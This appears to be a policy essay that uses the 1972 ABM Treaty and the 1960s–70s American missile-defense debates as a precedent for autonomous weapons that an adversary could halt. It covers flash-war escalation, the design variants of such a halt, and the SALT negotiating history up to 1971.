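# The ABM Treaty as a precedent for weapon halts that an adversary can trigger

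## What the 1972 treaty limited and what a rival-triggered halt would be

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in force from 1972 to 2002, was an agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to leave almost all of their territory undefended against each other's long-range nuclear missiles. It raises the question of whether a state can rationally leave itself open to a rival that could destroy it. Many militaries now own weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves, and a state could in principle build in a command that lets an adversary stop them. If it made sense to go without missile defenses, would it also make sense to give a rival such a command?

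Both ideas can benefit the state that adopts them, even though they look at first like gifts to the enemy. Patell and Guest (2026) argue in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States might reassure countries that fear its future AI, that the point of restraint is to benefit the state that shows it. A war that a frightened rival starts to prevent its own ruin would be extremely damaging even for the winner, so a state can be better off giving up the option that frightens its rival. They cite the Cold War as a precedent, since American planners at times shaped their nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war. The political scientist Robert Jervis made the underlying point about arms control in general, that a state's own security policies can bring on wars it could have avoided without sacrificing any of its core values. The argument holds only if the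 rival's fear is real, giving up the option reduces that fear, and the option is worth less than the risk it creates.

### Missiles, interceptors and the two kinds of strike

A ballistic missile burns its engines for the first few minutes of flight, then coasts along an arc until its warhead falls on the target. An intercontinental one takes about half an hour to fly from Russia to the United States. An interceptor is a missile launched to destroy the warhead in flight. The ABM Treaty (1972) defines an ABM system as consisting of interceptors, their launchers and the radars that guide them.

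A first strike is an attack that aims to destroy the other side's weapons before it can use them, so that little or no retaliation follows. A second strike is that retaliation, and a second-strike force is the part of an arsenal that would survive to carry it out, such as missiles on submarines. Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary for most of the 1960s, based American policy on two concepts. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, he defined assured destruction as a clear ability to destroy Soviet or Chinese society even after a surprise attack. He defined damage limiting as reducing, "by both offensive and defensive means", the harm an enemy could do to the United States and its allies. In another memorandum with the same title, he called deterring a Soviet nuclear attack the foundation of American security. Deterrence in this sense depends on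 the second strike, because an attacker holds back when it expects unacceptable damage in return.

A missile shield can alarm a rival because it is close to useless to a state that suffers a first strike but quite valuable to one that launches it. In an invented example, a country has 1,000 warheads and its rival has a shield that can stop 80. If the country fires everything first, 920 warheads arrive. If the rival fires first and destroys 900 on the ground, the country can answer with only 100, of which 20 arrive. In general, if a share *s* of *N* warheads survives the first strike and the shield can stop *d* of them, then *sN − d* get through.

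The example does not show that a shield makes attack attractive, because even 20 nuclear warheads would be a catastrophe. The result also depends heavily on *s*. If half the force survives, 420 warheads arrive. But the country facing the shield cannot inspect its rival's intentions, so it has to plan for a bad crisis in which the rival's leaders might think war was coming anyway and prefer being hit by 20 warheads to being hit by 920. McNamara acknowledged that the Soviets seemed to see American forces as a possible first-strike threat, just as Americans saw theirs. Even a poor shield can raise fears of a first strike, because rivals plan for what it might become. The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of arms-control experts, calls it a paradox that strategic missile defences remain broadly ineffective against all but the most limited threats, yet still push other nuclear powers to enlarge and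 improve their arsenals.

### The bargain

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972. According to NTI, a nonprofit that tracks arms agreements, it entered into force on 3 October 1972 and ended on 13 June 2002, after the United States withdrew. Each side promised not to deploy a missile defence of its national territory or prepare the base for one, with a narrow exception for local sites. In return, each side gained confidence that its own retaliation would get through. The Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance* says this left both sides vulnerable, even at low numbers of offensive weapons, and so deterred each from attacking first. The signatories stated in the preamble that limits on missile defence would help to curb the race in offensive arms and make nuclear war less likely. The treaty did not require either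 side to give up offensive missiles. A separate interim agreement, signed the same day, dealt with those.

### Three things called vulnerability

Writers on this subject use "vulnerability" to mean a fact, a policy or a legal promise, and they often switch between these meanings within a single argument about the treaty.

Mutual vulnerability exists as a fact when each of two rivals can devastate the other even after being struck first, whatever either government thinks about it. The strategist Heather Williams, in Pacific Forum's *US-China Mutual Vulnerability* (2022), treats this as a technical matter of both states having forces that can survive a nuclear first strike and still inflict unacceptable damage. Perkovich, in *Engaging China on Strategic Stability and Mutual Vulnerability* (2022), takes the same view of the United States and China today and sees no technological way for either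 to escape it.

"Accepted vulnerability" means a decision not to try to escape vulnerability, and being vulnerable does not entail that decision. Perkovich wants Washington to acknowledge vulnerability "as a fact and necessary policy", but one can accept the fact and reject the policy. Donald Brennan, the American strategist who in 1969 put "mutual" in front of "assured destruction" to get the acronym MAD, took that position. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* recounts that he granted that technology and politics might make the condition inevitable for a time, but objected to perpetuating it when policymakers ought to have been looking for a way out.

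It is hard to tell whether a government has adopted a policy of mutual vulnerability. Williams distinguishes three kinds of evidence. Acknowledgement is explicit when leaders use the words "mutual vulnerability" or openly renounce superiority. Statements about the horrors of nuclear war are ambiguous. Tacit acknowledgement would show in the forces a state chooses not to build. Williams doubts that either superpower ever accepted mutual vulnerability by these standards. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev jointly declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, which many experts read as acceptance. But hours before signing, Reagan had told Gorbachev that their relationship of mutual destruction was "uncivilized" and that they should try to escape it. In 1982 the CIA had judged that Soviet leaders did not accept mutual vulnerability as a desirable or permanent basis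 for relations.

The ABM Treaty was different again, because it was a legal promise not to try. A government can drop a policy without telling anyone, but a party that wanted to leave the treaty had to give six months' notice and state its reasons.

A country can choose to remain vulnerable to a rival's missiles without a treaty obligation to do so. The United States had no such obligation to Russia after 2002, but according to the National Institute for Public Policy (2025), it designed its homeland missile defense only for limited attacks by countries such as North Korea. It relied on deterrence against Russia and China.

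A state can also promise to limit its missile defenses without adopting a policy of accepting vulnerability, and this matters more for anyone who cites the treaty as a precedent. McNamara's definition of damage limiting covered both offense and defense, and the treaty closed off only the defensive half. A state could comply fully and still try to escape vulnerability by building missiles accurate enough to destroy the other side's missiles in their silos. The 1972 signatures therefore do not by themselves prove that either government had accepted being vulnerable. Nor do they prove that either gave up much. If no defense of the time could have worked against a large attack, each side gave up something it could not have had, and that would be weak support for giving up something that does work.

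### Autonomous weapons and flash war

Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* notes that states have yet to agree fully on what an autonomous weapon is. This report uses the American definition, which is a weapon system that, once someone has activated it, can select and attack targets with no further human action. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote its directive on the subject, gave that definition in an interview with Jordan Schneider, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. By his count, around 40 militaries have deployed such weapons since the early 1980s, mostly for defence. One example is the Phalanx, a ship's gun with an automatic mode for when too many missiles arrive for a crew to handle.

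A flash war is unintended fighting or escalation that starts because automated systems react to each other faster than people can step in. Suppose two rival navies each keep 200 armed drones over the same strait. The first navy's drones are programmed to jam any foreign drone that comes within 300 metres. The second navy's drones are programmed to treat jamming as the start of an attack and shoot at the source. A gust pushes one drone inside the 300-metre limit. The first navy's drones start jamming, one of the second navy's drones shoots, and the first navy's software classes the shot as a general attack. Within twenty seconds, most of the 400 drones are in the water and the rest are heading for the ships that launched them, though neither admiral has given an order. The engineers on each side thought their own rules were prudent, but they had no chance to test them against the other side's.

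The term borrows from the stock market's "flash crashes", in which trading algorithms react to each other's moves and prices collapse in minutes. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies the idea to national defence systems, where a single error could set off a spiral of attacks and counter-attacks. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, pointed out the main difference in *Foreign Policy*'s *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018). Regulators have given markets circuit breakers, which halt trading in a stock when its price moves too fast, but battlefields have no equivalent. Scharre later told the podcast 80,000 Hours that there is no way to call a timeout in a war.

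### The halt and its variants

The admirals in the strait could each have an off switch for their own drones, but whoever used it first would leave a motionless fleet facing one that was still shooting. A market circuit breaker avoids this problem by halting all traders at once, but two hostile navies have no equivalent of an exchange to impose a halt on both. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania nevertheless suggests circuit breakers as a model for military AI. If no third party can impose the pause, the command to halt would have to pass between the combatants.

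A rival-triggered halt is a command that a state builds into its own weapons and that stops them when an adversary sends it. Plans for off switches normally leave the switch with the weapons' owner, as two proposals do. *How to De-Escalate a Cyber Conflict* (2022) recommends that states build cyber weapons they can turn off, keep control central, and ensure that nobody can interfere when national leaders decide to stop. *Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014) proposes switching rules for armed robots, including one for the end of hostilities that works in conjunction with a command centre.

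A drone ordered to stop might hold its fire, hover, land or fly home. A ballistic missile cannot pause in flight, so the only possible halt after launch is a postlaunch destruct, a command that destroys the missile before it lands. Both weapons need an active receiver to get the order, but Horowitz expects effective autonomous weapons generally to operate without data links. Some Ukrainian drones already complete the last stretch of an attack on their own when jamming cuts the connection. A halt would therefore require a communication link that designers have good military reasons to remove.

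Designs for a halt could differ on three points, and the answers change the proposal a great deal.

A halt can be one-sided or mutual. In a one-sided halt, only the receiver's weapons stop, so the sender can freeze a fleet and then sink it. In a mutual halt, the sender's weapons stop too, which discourages abuse, but the receiver must be able to trust that they really have stopped.

The halt also needs a duration, which can be fixed or open-ended. A fixed pause works like a market circuit breaker. The weapons stop for, say, ten minutes while the admirals telephone each other, then become usable again unless someone decides otherwise. Even ten minutes can favour one side, such as the one with reinforcements nearby. An open-ended halt amounts to disarmament while it lasts, because the weapons stay unusable until both governments, or perhaps only the sender, decide to lift it.

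The weapons' owner might also have an override, a way to switch the halt off or ignore it. An override leaves the owner with little risk, but it means the rival can't rely much on the halt. Without one, the halt comes close to what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, an action after which a state would find it difficult or impossible to do what its rivals fear. But a forged signal or a software fault could then leave the owner helpless. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) makes a related point, that a commitment nobody can revoke may deter or reassure but also removes the chance to correct a mistake. Its example is Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", the automated Soviet system for guaranteeing nuclear retaliation if the leadership could no longer order it. The mistakes would differ, because Perimeter committed its owner to firing and a halt commits its owner to not firing. Even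 with an override, people may fail to use it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the operators of an American missile-defence system had a minute to overrule it but trusted it, and it shot down a British aircraft, killing both people on board.

The mildest rival-triggered halt is a mutual pause of a few minutes that either owner can cancel, which is little more than a fast hotline. The most extreme is a one-sided, open-ended halt with no override, which few governments would consider. The ABM Treaty could be a good precedent for one and a bad precedent for the other.

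The treaty banned nationwide missile defenses, which left each side's cities open to attack. Each side could tolerate this because it still controlled its own missiles and knew they would get through. All of the halt variants would instead let a rival stop the weapons themselves, including those the owner would need to respond to an attack.

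## 1961 to 1968: the American case against defending cities

For most of the 1960s, officials in Washington argued about whether to defend American cities against Soviet missiles. McNamara opposed it, partly for technical reasons. He also argued that even a working defense would do little good, because the Soviet Union would build enough extra missiles to get through it.

### Shooting down a warhead

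The US Army began developing its first system against long-range missiles, Nike-Zeus, in the mid-1950s. Outside the atmosphere, a light decoy follows the same path as a heavy warhead and can look much like it on radar. Air slows the decoy more on the way down, which separates the two, but Zeus accelerated too slowly to wait for that. In his December 1966 memorandum on missile defense, McNamara explained that its crews would have had to fire long before the target reached the atmosphere, and that they planned to use three interceptors against each missile. The radars turned mechanically and could follow few objects at a time, so an attacker could overwhelm them by sending more. In 1959 the Army proposed 120 batteries at a cost of $13 billion to $14 billion. President Eisenhower wanted more testing first. That seems to have been wise, since McNamara later reckoned that the Army would have had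 to tear out and replace most of the system almost before it came into service.

Nike-X, the successor to Nike Zeus, fixed many of the earlier system's weaknesses. Its radars steered their beams electronically and could track many more objects. Its short-range interceptor, Sprint, could climb to 80,000 feet in ten seconds, so the crew could wait to fire until the atmosphere had stripped away the simpler decoys. Each Sprint battery covered a circle about 25 miles in radius, but an attacker could explode warheads on the ground outside the circle and let the wind carry the fallout in. So the Pentagon added Spartan, which was meant to intercept warheads in space, more than 400 nautical miles from its launcher, and destroy them with X-rays from its own nuclear explosion.

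Better decoys might still fool the radars. A nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere also creates a region that blocks radar, an effect known as blackout. The defender's own interceptors could cause it, or the attacker could cause it deliberately by setting off a few warheads early. McNamara admitted that he did not know how many the Soviets would need. Programmers would also have to prepare the computers for every form an attack might take, and only a war could fully test their work.

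Single interceptions were clearly possible, though. According to the Defense Department's *Production and Deployment of the NIKE-X* (1966), a draft of the same memorandum dated 2 December, Zeus missiles had succeeded in 10 of 14 attempts to intercept test missiles fired from California. Sprint had managed one complete success in six flights. It was reasonable to expect a large defense to stop some of the warheads in a large attack, but nobody could say how many.

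### McNamara's numbers

By late 1966 President Johnson could not put the decision off much longer. The Soviets were building a missile defense around Moscow, Congress had voted about $168 million to prepare for production of Nike-X, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to start at once. McNamara compared two versions of Nike-X. Posture A would have 1,200 Spartans covering the whole country and 1,100 Sprints, mostly around the 25 largest cities, for $9.9 billion. Posture B would have the same number of Spartans but 7,300 Sprints, defending 50 cities, for $19.4 billion. He warned that, based on past experience, the true costs would be 50 to 100 percent higher.

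Despite his technical doubts, he then assumed that the interceptors would work well and estimated how many Americans would die in an all-out nuclear war in 1976. He made estimates both for the case where the Soviets ignored the new defense and for the case where they responded by adding missiles on mobile launchers, 200 against Posture A or 650 against Posture B.

| US deaths (millions) | Soviets strike first, no reaction to the defense | Soviets strike first, after adding missiles | US strikes first, no Soviet reaction to the defense | US strikes first, after Soviets add missiles |
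|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new defense | 100 | – | 80 | – |
| Posture A | 15 | 90 | 15 | 75 |
| Posture B | 10 | 75 | 5 | 70 |

If the Soviets did not respond to Posture A, it would save 85 million lives in a war that they started, and the case for building it would be overwhelming. If they added the missiles, it would save only 10 million. McNamara thought a reaction was virtually certain, and he concluded that the damage from a heavy Soviet attack "would not be reduced in any meaningful sense".

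McNamara expected the Soviets to react to the figures in the two right-hand columns. If the United States struck first, Soviet retaliation would kill 80 million Americans without a defense but only 15 million with Posture A, and the threat of that smaller loss might no longer be enough to deter a first strike. At a meeting in Texas on 6 December, McNamara told Johnson that the Soviet Union would lose 70 million people in such a war and the United States only 15 million. Censors cut this comparison from the official edition, but it survives in a transcription, *Notes on Meeting with the President in Austin, Texas* (1966). McNamara thought the Soviets needed assured destruction for essentially the same reasons as the Americans did, so he expected them to rebuild their ability to kill something like 80 million. The United States would then have to expand both its defense and its offense. He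 told the president that after two decades and up to $40 billion of spending on each side, neither would be better off.

The best evidence for this cycle of action and reaction came from the United States. In five or six years it had spent about $1.2 billion developing decoys and other aids to get its missiles past a Soviet defense. It was also buying missiles that carried several separately aimed warheads (MIRVs), partly as a hedge against such a defense. US intelligence could not tell at first whether Tallinn, one of the two Soviet systems behind this worry, was meant only for shooting down aircraft. The State Department's *Summary* of these documents says that Tallinn turned out to be weak and no major threat to American retaliation. McNamara told the Austin meeting that "we have over-reacted". If the Americans responded this strongly to a defense that barely existed, the Soviets would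 probably respond to a real one, though a poorer country would not necessarily match it in full.

Hornig wrote in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology* that a key question was whether the Soviets would see an American defense as an answer to their own or as an escalation. That depended partly on what Tallinn was. If it was only an air defense, the Soviets had just 96 missile defense launchers under construction, all around one city, and a shield over the whole United States would look much more like an escalation.

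### What a Soviet reaction would cost

McNamara's tables do not support his conclusion as firmly as he stated it. Even after the Soviets had added 650 missiles, Posture B would save 25 million Americans, about one in eight of the population, in a war that the Soviets started. McNamara had explained in a 1966 memorandum why some of this benefit would remain. Extra missiles that could survive an American attack would restore the Soviets' ability to retaliate, but would not fully restore the damage they could do by striking first.

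Whether 25 million lives are "meaningful" depends on the purpose of the defense. The difference between 75 million and 100 million dead hardly matters for deterrence, because no sane government would start a war expecting either, but it matters enormously for damage limitation. At McNamara's price, Posture B comes to a little under $800 for each life saved if war happens. If the chance of war during the system's lifetime were one in a hundred, the figure would be about $78,000, or twice that if costs doubled, which does not seem extravagant.

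If building the defense makes war more likely, the added risk could offset the lives it saves. Posture B cuts American deaths in a war by a quarter, so if it also raised the chance of war by a third, expected deaths would be the same as with no defense. For Posture A, a rise of one-ninth would be enough. In the memorandum, McNamara claimed only that a defense would not make a Soviet attack any less likely, not that it would make war more likely.

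He also had to guess how many American deaths the Soviets would think enough to deter the United States. For several possible numbers, he estimated how much the Soviets would have to spend on mobile missiles for each dollar the Americans spent on defense.

| US deaths that the Soviets think will deter (millions) | Soviet cost of offsetting each US dollar |
|---|---|
| 22 | $0.25 |
| 33 | $0.50 |
| 44 | $1.00 |
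| 55 | $1.25 |
| 66 | $1.67 |

On these figures, the common argument against missile defense, that offense is cheaper, is true only below 44 million American deaths. If the Soviet government settled for killing 22 million, it could offset the defense for a quarter of its price, but the same retaliation would have killed 80 million without the defense. If it insisted on 80 million, as McNamara told Johnson it would, it could cancel the defense's benefit in that kind of war only by outspending the United States by more than five to three.

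McNamara had other figures that supported his case better. His earlier memorandum priced the 200 mobile missiles at about $10 billion over ten years and the 650 at about $20 billion, close to the cost of the two American defenses. These forces would bring deaths in retaliation back up to 75 and 70 million, respectively. The prices are hard to reconcile with the table of cost ratios, and the two documents may have counted costs differently. The 2 December draft also described a cheaper reaction. By putting MIRVs and decoys on their large SS-9 missiles, the Soviets could substantially neutralize the defense in a first strike "at a fraction of the cost". Even so, the Defense Department put American deaths in that case at about 60 million with Posture B, 40 million fewer than with no defense. McNamara left the passage out of the later version.

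All these figures are rough. They count deaths from blast and fallout but not from firestorms, disease or the breakdown of ordinary life, and McNamara noted that small changes in the pattern of attack would alter them greatly. Time's article *The ABM* gives the estimates he presented in 1967 for two schemes of similar size. The costs had risen to $12.2 billion and $21.7 billion. Expected deaths if the Soviet Union did not react had risen to 40 million and 30 million, compared with 120 million with no defense.

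McNamara's case therefore depended more on Soviet determination than on price. He believed the Soviets would pay whatever it took to keep their deterrent, because he would have done the same. His own department was already doing so. He told the Austin meeting that the United States had to maintain its second-strike force "at whatever cost", and he recommended restraint only in defending cities.

### The case for building

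General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, made the opposite case at Austin. According to the State Department's *Draft Notes of Meeting* (1966), he denied that anyone could confidently predict the Soviet reaction. He said that building more missiles would leave the Soviets less money for other things, that putting several warheads on each missile would reduce the total explosive power delivered, and that Soviet planners would be seriously uncertain about how to target defended sites. Wheeler argued that deterrence was a state of mind as well as a matter of technology, so a defense would strengthen it whatever the Soviets did. He thought that Nike-X might save 30 to 50 million lives, and that refusing to build it would deny those people a chance to survive.

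The Army's chief of staff added that there were limits on what the Soviets could do in response. McNamara answered that an Air Force study and an intelligence estimate had both found that the Soviets would have to react. This does not really answer the objection, since a government can badly need a response and still be unable to pay for all of it. Johnson asked whether the United States would be better off with a defense if the Soviets did nothing. McNamara agreed that it would, but called Soviet inaction "inconceivable".

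Wheeler's case contradicted itself. He wanted a defense partly to show that the United States was not planning a first strike. But he also complained that the Soviet programs could "reduce our first-strike capability", and he hoped to keep the nuclear advantage that he thought had helped during the Cuban missile crisis. The Pentagon's Joint History Office confirms that the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to preserve American nuclear superiority. A Soviet general who read the notes of the meeting would have found good reasons to ask for more missiles. But in early 1967 the Chiefs did not object to exploring with Moscow how to level off both offensive and defensive missiles, though they still wanted to start deploying Nike-X.

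Donald Brennan, the strategist who gave MAD its acronym, told Time that even a flawed defense discourages an attack by complicating it, and that the offense now needed as much effort as the defense to keep pace. Simon Ramo, vice chairman of the electronics company TRW, replied that he could wreck the system with a tenth of its budget. Brennan's estimate matches the middle row of McNamara's cost table. Ramo's is well below the table's lowest estimate, though he may have had decoys in mind rather than mobile missiles.

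Brennan also suggested that if both countries agreed to emphasize defense, they might easily agree on a ceiling for offensive forces. This seriously challenges McNamara's argument, because a ceiling would forbid the additional Soviet missiles it relied on. Without those missiles, Posture A would hold American deaths to 15 million instead of 90 million.

The difficulty with Brennan's plan was the transition. Suppose that each side has 1,000 warheads, that half of them would survive a first strike, and that each side builds a defense able to stop 500. A country that fires first would get 500 warheads through, and its defense would stop all 500 that the other side had left to retaliate with. Each side could then attack without fear of retaliation, which would be extremely dangerous in a crisis. The danger disappears if the defenses can stop all 1,000 warheads or if both sides cut their arsenals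 to 500. So the plan needed either far better defenses than anyone had or deep cuts in offensive missiles, and both governments would have had to trust each other in the meantime.

### Kosygin at Glassboro

Soviet leaders did not at first accept McNamara's reasoning. In February 1967 Premier Alexei Kosygin discussed missile defense in London with Prime Minister Harold Wilson and his foreign secretary. The State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967) contains an American official's notes copied from parts of the British record. In them, Kosygin calls the American position "obscurantism and misanthropy" and asks what kind of philosophy concerns itself with "killing people in the cheapest possible way". He said that if every country could perfect its defenses, nuclear war would be neutralized and mankind could live in peace.

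But Kosygin also said he fully understood the view that one side's defenses stimulate the other side's offense. He did not want to develop ABM systems, because they were very costly, and his government had made no final decision. He predicted that any money saved on defense would go into offensive weapons. He seems to have objected to the morality of McNamara's argument more than to its logic.

Kosygin met Johnson that June in Glassboro, New Jersey. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from their lunch on 25 June, Johnson asked him twice when and where McNamara could meet Soviet representatives. Johnson said he had held off authorizing a full missile defense so that the two governments could explore the question first. Kosygin replied that he could not agree to talks that appeared to cover only defensive systems. When Johnson said he meant offensive ones too, Kosygin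 said he saw little chance of disarmament while the Vietnam War continued and the Middle East remained unsettled. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State* (Read, 1967) recorded that Kosygin was still shocked by a speech in which McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones, which Kosygin considered a "commercial approach".

McNamara tried to explain at lunch why missile defenses were destabilizing, and the National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused". A letter of August 1967 (National Security Archive, 1967) recounts a private conversation, apparently with a Soviet diplomat, who thought it had been a mistake to have McNamara speak in front of so many people. According to the letter, the lunch had also broken up before McNamara finished. The same diplomat indicated that the Soviet government had debated the problem at length,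 so Kosygin's lectures on the virtues of defense may not have reflected a settled policy. But in the summer of 1967 there was no sign that Moscow would agree to leave its cities undefended, and the United States had to decide what to do without such an agreement.

### A light defense against China

In August 1967 McNamara was writing a speech to announce a missile defense. *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson* (1967), dated 2 August, described the planned defense as a thin system directed at China, which had tested nuclear weapons but did not yet have missiles that could reach the United States.

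The Army had already proposed a light defense aimed mainly at China, which a panel of government scientists reviewed in the President's Science Advisory Committee's *Proposed Army-BTL Ballistic Missile Defense System*. In a draft memorandum of 2 December 1966, McNamara still opposed starting to deploy a defense for any purpose, and pointed out that China would need longer to build a significant missile force than the United States would need to build a defense. Four days later, at Austin, Johnson repeatedly asked for a middle course, and McNamara offered a limited system as a fallback. In the later version of his memorandum, McNamara recommended a limited system costing about $4 billion and estimated that 25 Chinese missiles would kill 5 million Americans without it and none with it. He probably changed his mind because the president wanted a compromise, since nothing in the Chinese program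 explains such a quick change.

The choice had a strategic rationale. McNamara expected China's force to stay small enough that modest additions to the defense could keep the possible damage low until well after 1985. He was prepared to leave American cities open to Soviet attack because he thought the Soviet Union would always restore its ability to destroy them. He recommended trying to escape vulnerability where he thought the United States could do so at a reasonable price. This suggests that his policy toward Moscow did not rest on a general belief that vulnerability is good for peace.

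The light system would also defend some of the silos that housed Minuteman, the main American land-based missile. In the worst case that McNamara considered, with large and accurate Soviet forces in 1974, it would raise the number of Minuteman missiles that survived a first strike from 90 to 280. Defending silos alarms a rival less than defending cities, because it protects a country's ability to retaliate without weakening the rival's. But it was harder to sell to the public, which McNamara expected to want protection for people before missiles.

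McNamara gave the speech in San Francisco on 18 September 1967. He said in its opening part that the United States kept more than 2,200 nuclear weapons on alert, and that 400 of them could destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry (McNamara, 1967, *Mutual Deterrence*). He warned of a nuclear "action-reaction phenomenon", in which the Soviets would respond to a heavy American defense by adding enough offensive forces to cancel it out (University of Toronto Libraries, *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*). He then announced that the United States would build a light defense against China. The press report *U.S. to Build Missile Defense but Still Wants Arms Controls* put the cost at $5 billion. He conceded that only "marginal grounds" supported the decision, and opponents of the system quoted that phrase for years.

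In the same speech, as quoted in the newspaper editorial *The Wrong Race* (1967), McNamara spoke of a "mad momentum" in new nuclear weapons and warned of pressure to expand the system into a heavy one against the Soviets. He had foreseen this pressure in 1966, when he wrote that people in less protected places such as Tampa and Sacramento would ask why their taxes were defending New York, and that a defense against the Soviet Union would end up costing about $40 billion over ten years. His deputy, Cyrus Vance, had told Johnson that Posture A would in practice turn into Posture B. If they were right, an American government would struggle to keep a promise to build only a small defense, and the Soviet government would find such a promise hard to believe.

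Some people supported the thin system for reasons that had little to do with China. A Rand Corporation expert told Time, in *The Missing Card*, that it would give the United States a card to play in negotiations, and Mike Mansfield, the Senate majority leader, hoped it might lead to talks. Domestic politics mattered too. Time repeated a joke that the system, by then called Sentinel, was really a defense against American Republicans, who were likely to accuse Johnson of leaving the country undefended as the 1968 election approached.

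By the magazine's account, Johnson might well have halted Sentinel in the summer of 1968 if he could have started arms-control talks with the Soviets. A message confirming that he was willing to negotiate was on his desk, unsigned, the night in August when the Soviet ambassador told him that Soviet troops were invading Czechoslovakia. Johnson dropped the plan to negotiate and left both Sentinel and the talks to Richard Nixon.

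## 1969 to 1972: why each side signed and what the treaty said

Richard Nixon took office in January 1969 committed to building a missile defense, and in May 1972 he signed a treaty that banned a nationwide one. It matters for the precedent whether his government decided the country was safer without such a defense or could not get the money to build it.

### Safeguard and the Senate

In March 1969 Nixon's defense secretary, Melvin Laird, proposed replacing Sentinel with a system called Safeguard. It would use the same interceptors and radars, but at a dozen sites instead of 17. The first two sites, at Grand Forks in North Dakota and Malmstrom in Montana, would protect Minuteman silos. Later sites would guard cities against a small Chinese attack or an accidental Soviet launch. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, writes that Laird and his deputy, David Packard, expected American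 computers and electronics to produce a far better defense than the Soviets could build. Many in the Pentagon saw Safeguard as only a first step.

In May 1969, officials from the State Department, the Pentagon, the CIA and other agencies finished a study to prepare for arms talks with Moscow. Gerard Smith, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and would soon lead the American negotiators, sent it to the White House. *NSSM-28 Report* (Smith, 1969) estimated that a nuclear war would kill 100 to 120 million people on each side, whoever struck first. It also concluded that programs meant to win a significant advantage "would appear to be futile", because either country could defeat the other's attempts to take away its deterrent. Everyone on the committee agreed to the report, including the representative of the Joint Chiefs.

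Few, if any, official statements recognized mutual vulnerability as a fact more clearly, but this one did not make accepting that vulnerability American policy. The same study still listed limiting damage and coming out ahead in a nuclear war among American objectives. According to the study, MIRVs, more accurate warheads and area defenses were partly meant to serve those objectives.

Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, disliked the idea of giving up missile defense altogether, and seems not to have believed that the United States was safer when the Soviet Union could destroy it. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr 2001) summarizes a memorandum of 23 May 1969 in which he told Nixon that a ban was "probably not in our interest", because it would help the Soviets retaliate after an American first strike. He suspected that the amount of damage the Soviets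 could do in return would affect a president's resolve in a crisis. Kissinger wanted to slow the arms race, but on terms that preserved, as Maurer quotes him, "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best".

Many senators opposed Safeguard because they worried about an arms race, the influence of the arms industry and whether the system would work. Most of the scientists who spoke publicly also opposed it. Herman Kahn, a strategist who thought the debate one-sided, estimated that about 90 percent of publicly active defense scientists opposed missile defense. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on the first phase, and Vice President Spiro Agnew cast the deciding vote in favor. Nixon had money to start on two sites but little prospect of getting the other ten.

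### The offer of April 1970

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki in November 1969. The chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, expressed concern that missile defenses were destabilizing, which was close to the argument Kosygin had found offensive two years earlier. Kissinger nevertheless advised Nixon that the Soviets probably wanted a limited system against attacks by third countries, and Nixon wrote in the margin, "This is what they will insist on."

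In April 1970 the United States proposed that each side defend only its capital. The Soviets accepted almost at once. This was awkward because Congress was still debating sites in North Dakota and Montana that such a deal would rule out. Laird warned that news of the Soviet position could damage Safeguard in Congress. Senators would have less reason to pay for a nationwide system if the Soviets would settle for one site each.

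It is not clear why the White House made an offer it didn't want. Kissinger professed not to know, telling Harold Brown, a member of the SALT delegation, in August 1971: "I often make mistakes but usually I know why afterward." Burr suggests that Nixon and Kissinger may have expected a refusal, which would have strengthened their request to Congress for more sites. Maurer gives more weight to the Pentagon. He argues that by the fall of 1969 Laird and Packard had concluded that Congress would not fund the full system, so they wanted to hold the Soviets to whatever level Congress would allow the United States. Both explanations could be true.

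The Americans then spent two years trying to get better terms. Burr's collection of negotiating records allows a fairly complete list of the proposals.

| Date | American proposal | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| April 1970 | Each side defends its capital only | Accepted in principle |
| August 1970 | Capitals only, or no missile defense at all | Capitals only |
| March 1971 | Four silo-defense sites for the US, Moscow for the Soviets | Capitals only |
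| July 1971 | Each side picks its capital or three silo sites | Capitals only |
| September 1971 | Each side picks its capital or two silo sites | One capital site and one silo site each |
| Early April 1972 | One silo site each, plus either the capital or a second silo site | A capital site each, plus one silo site for the US and two for the Soviets |

In March 1971 Nixon told his secretary of state that he wanted the four-to-one proposal for the "sake of bringing our SALT position in line with our budget requests". He was asking Congress for up to four sites and feared that supporters of Safeguard would turn against the talks if the negotiators bargained those sites away. He knew that his delegation thought the Soviets would never agree, but he hoped the proposal would make them worry about a larger American system. Petr Pleshakov, a Soviet deputy minister, responded with "sharp but good-natured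 questions", and the Soviets asked why the Americans would not stick with their own earlier proposal.

The sites had little military value, and the main purpose of the American missile defense had become to be traded away. In January 1971 two members of Kissinger's staff reported that, against the worst Soviet threat expected in 1979, four Safeguard sites would save only about ten more Minuteman missiles than no defense would. They still wanted to continue the program as a bargaining chip. Kissinger told Brown that he had "no military rationale for the missile sites", but that the administration had asked Congress for them and that the sites put pressure on the Soviets.

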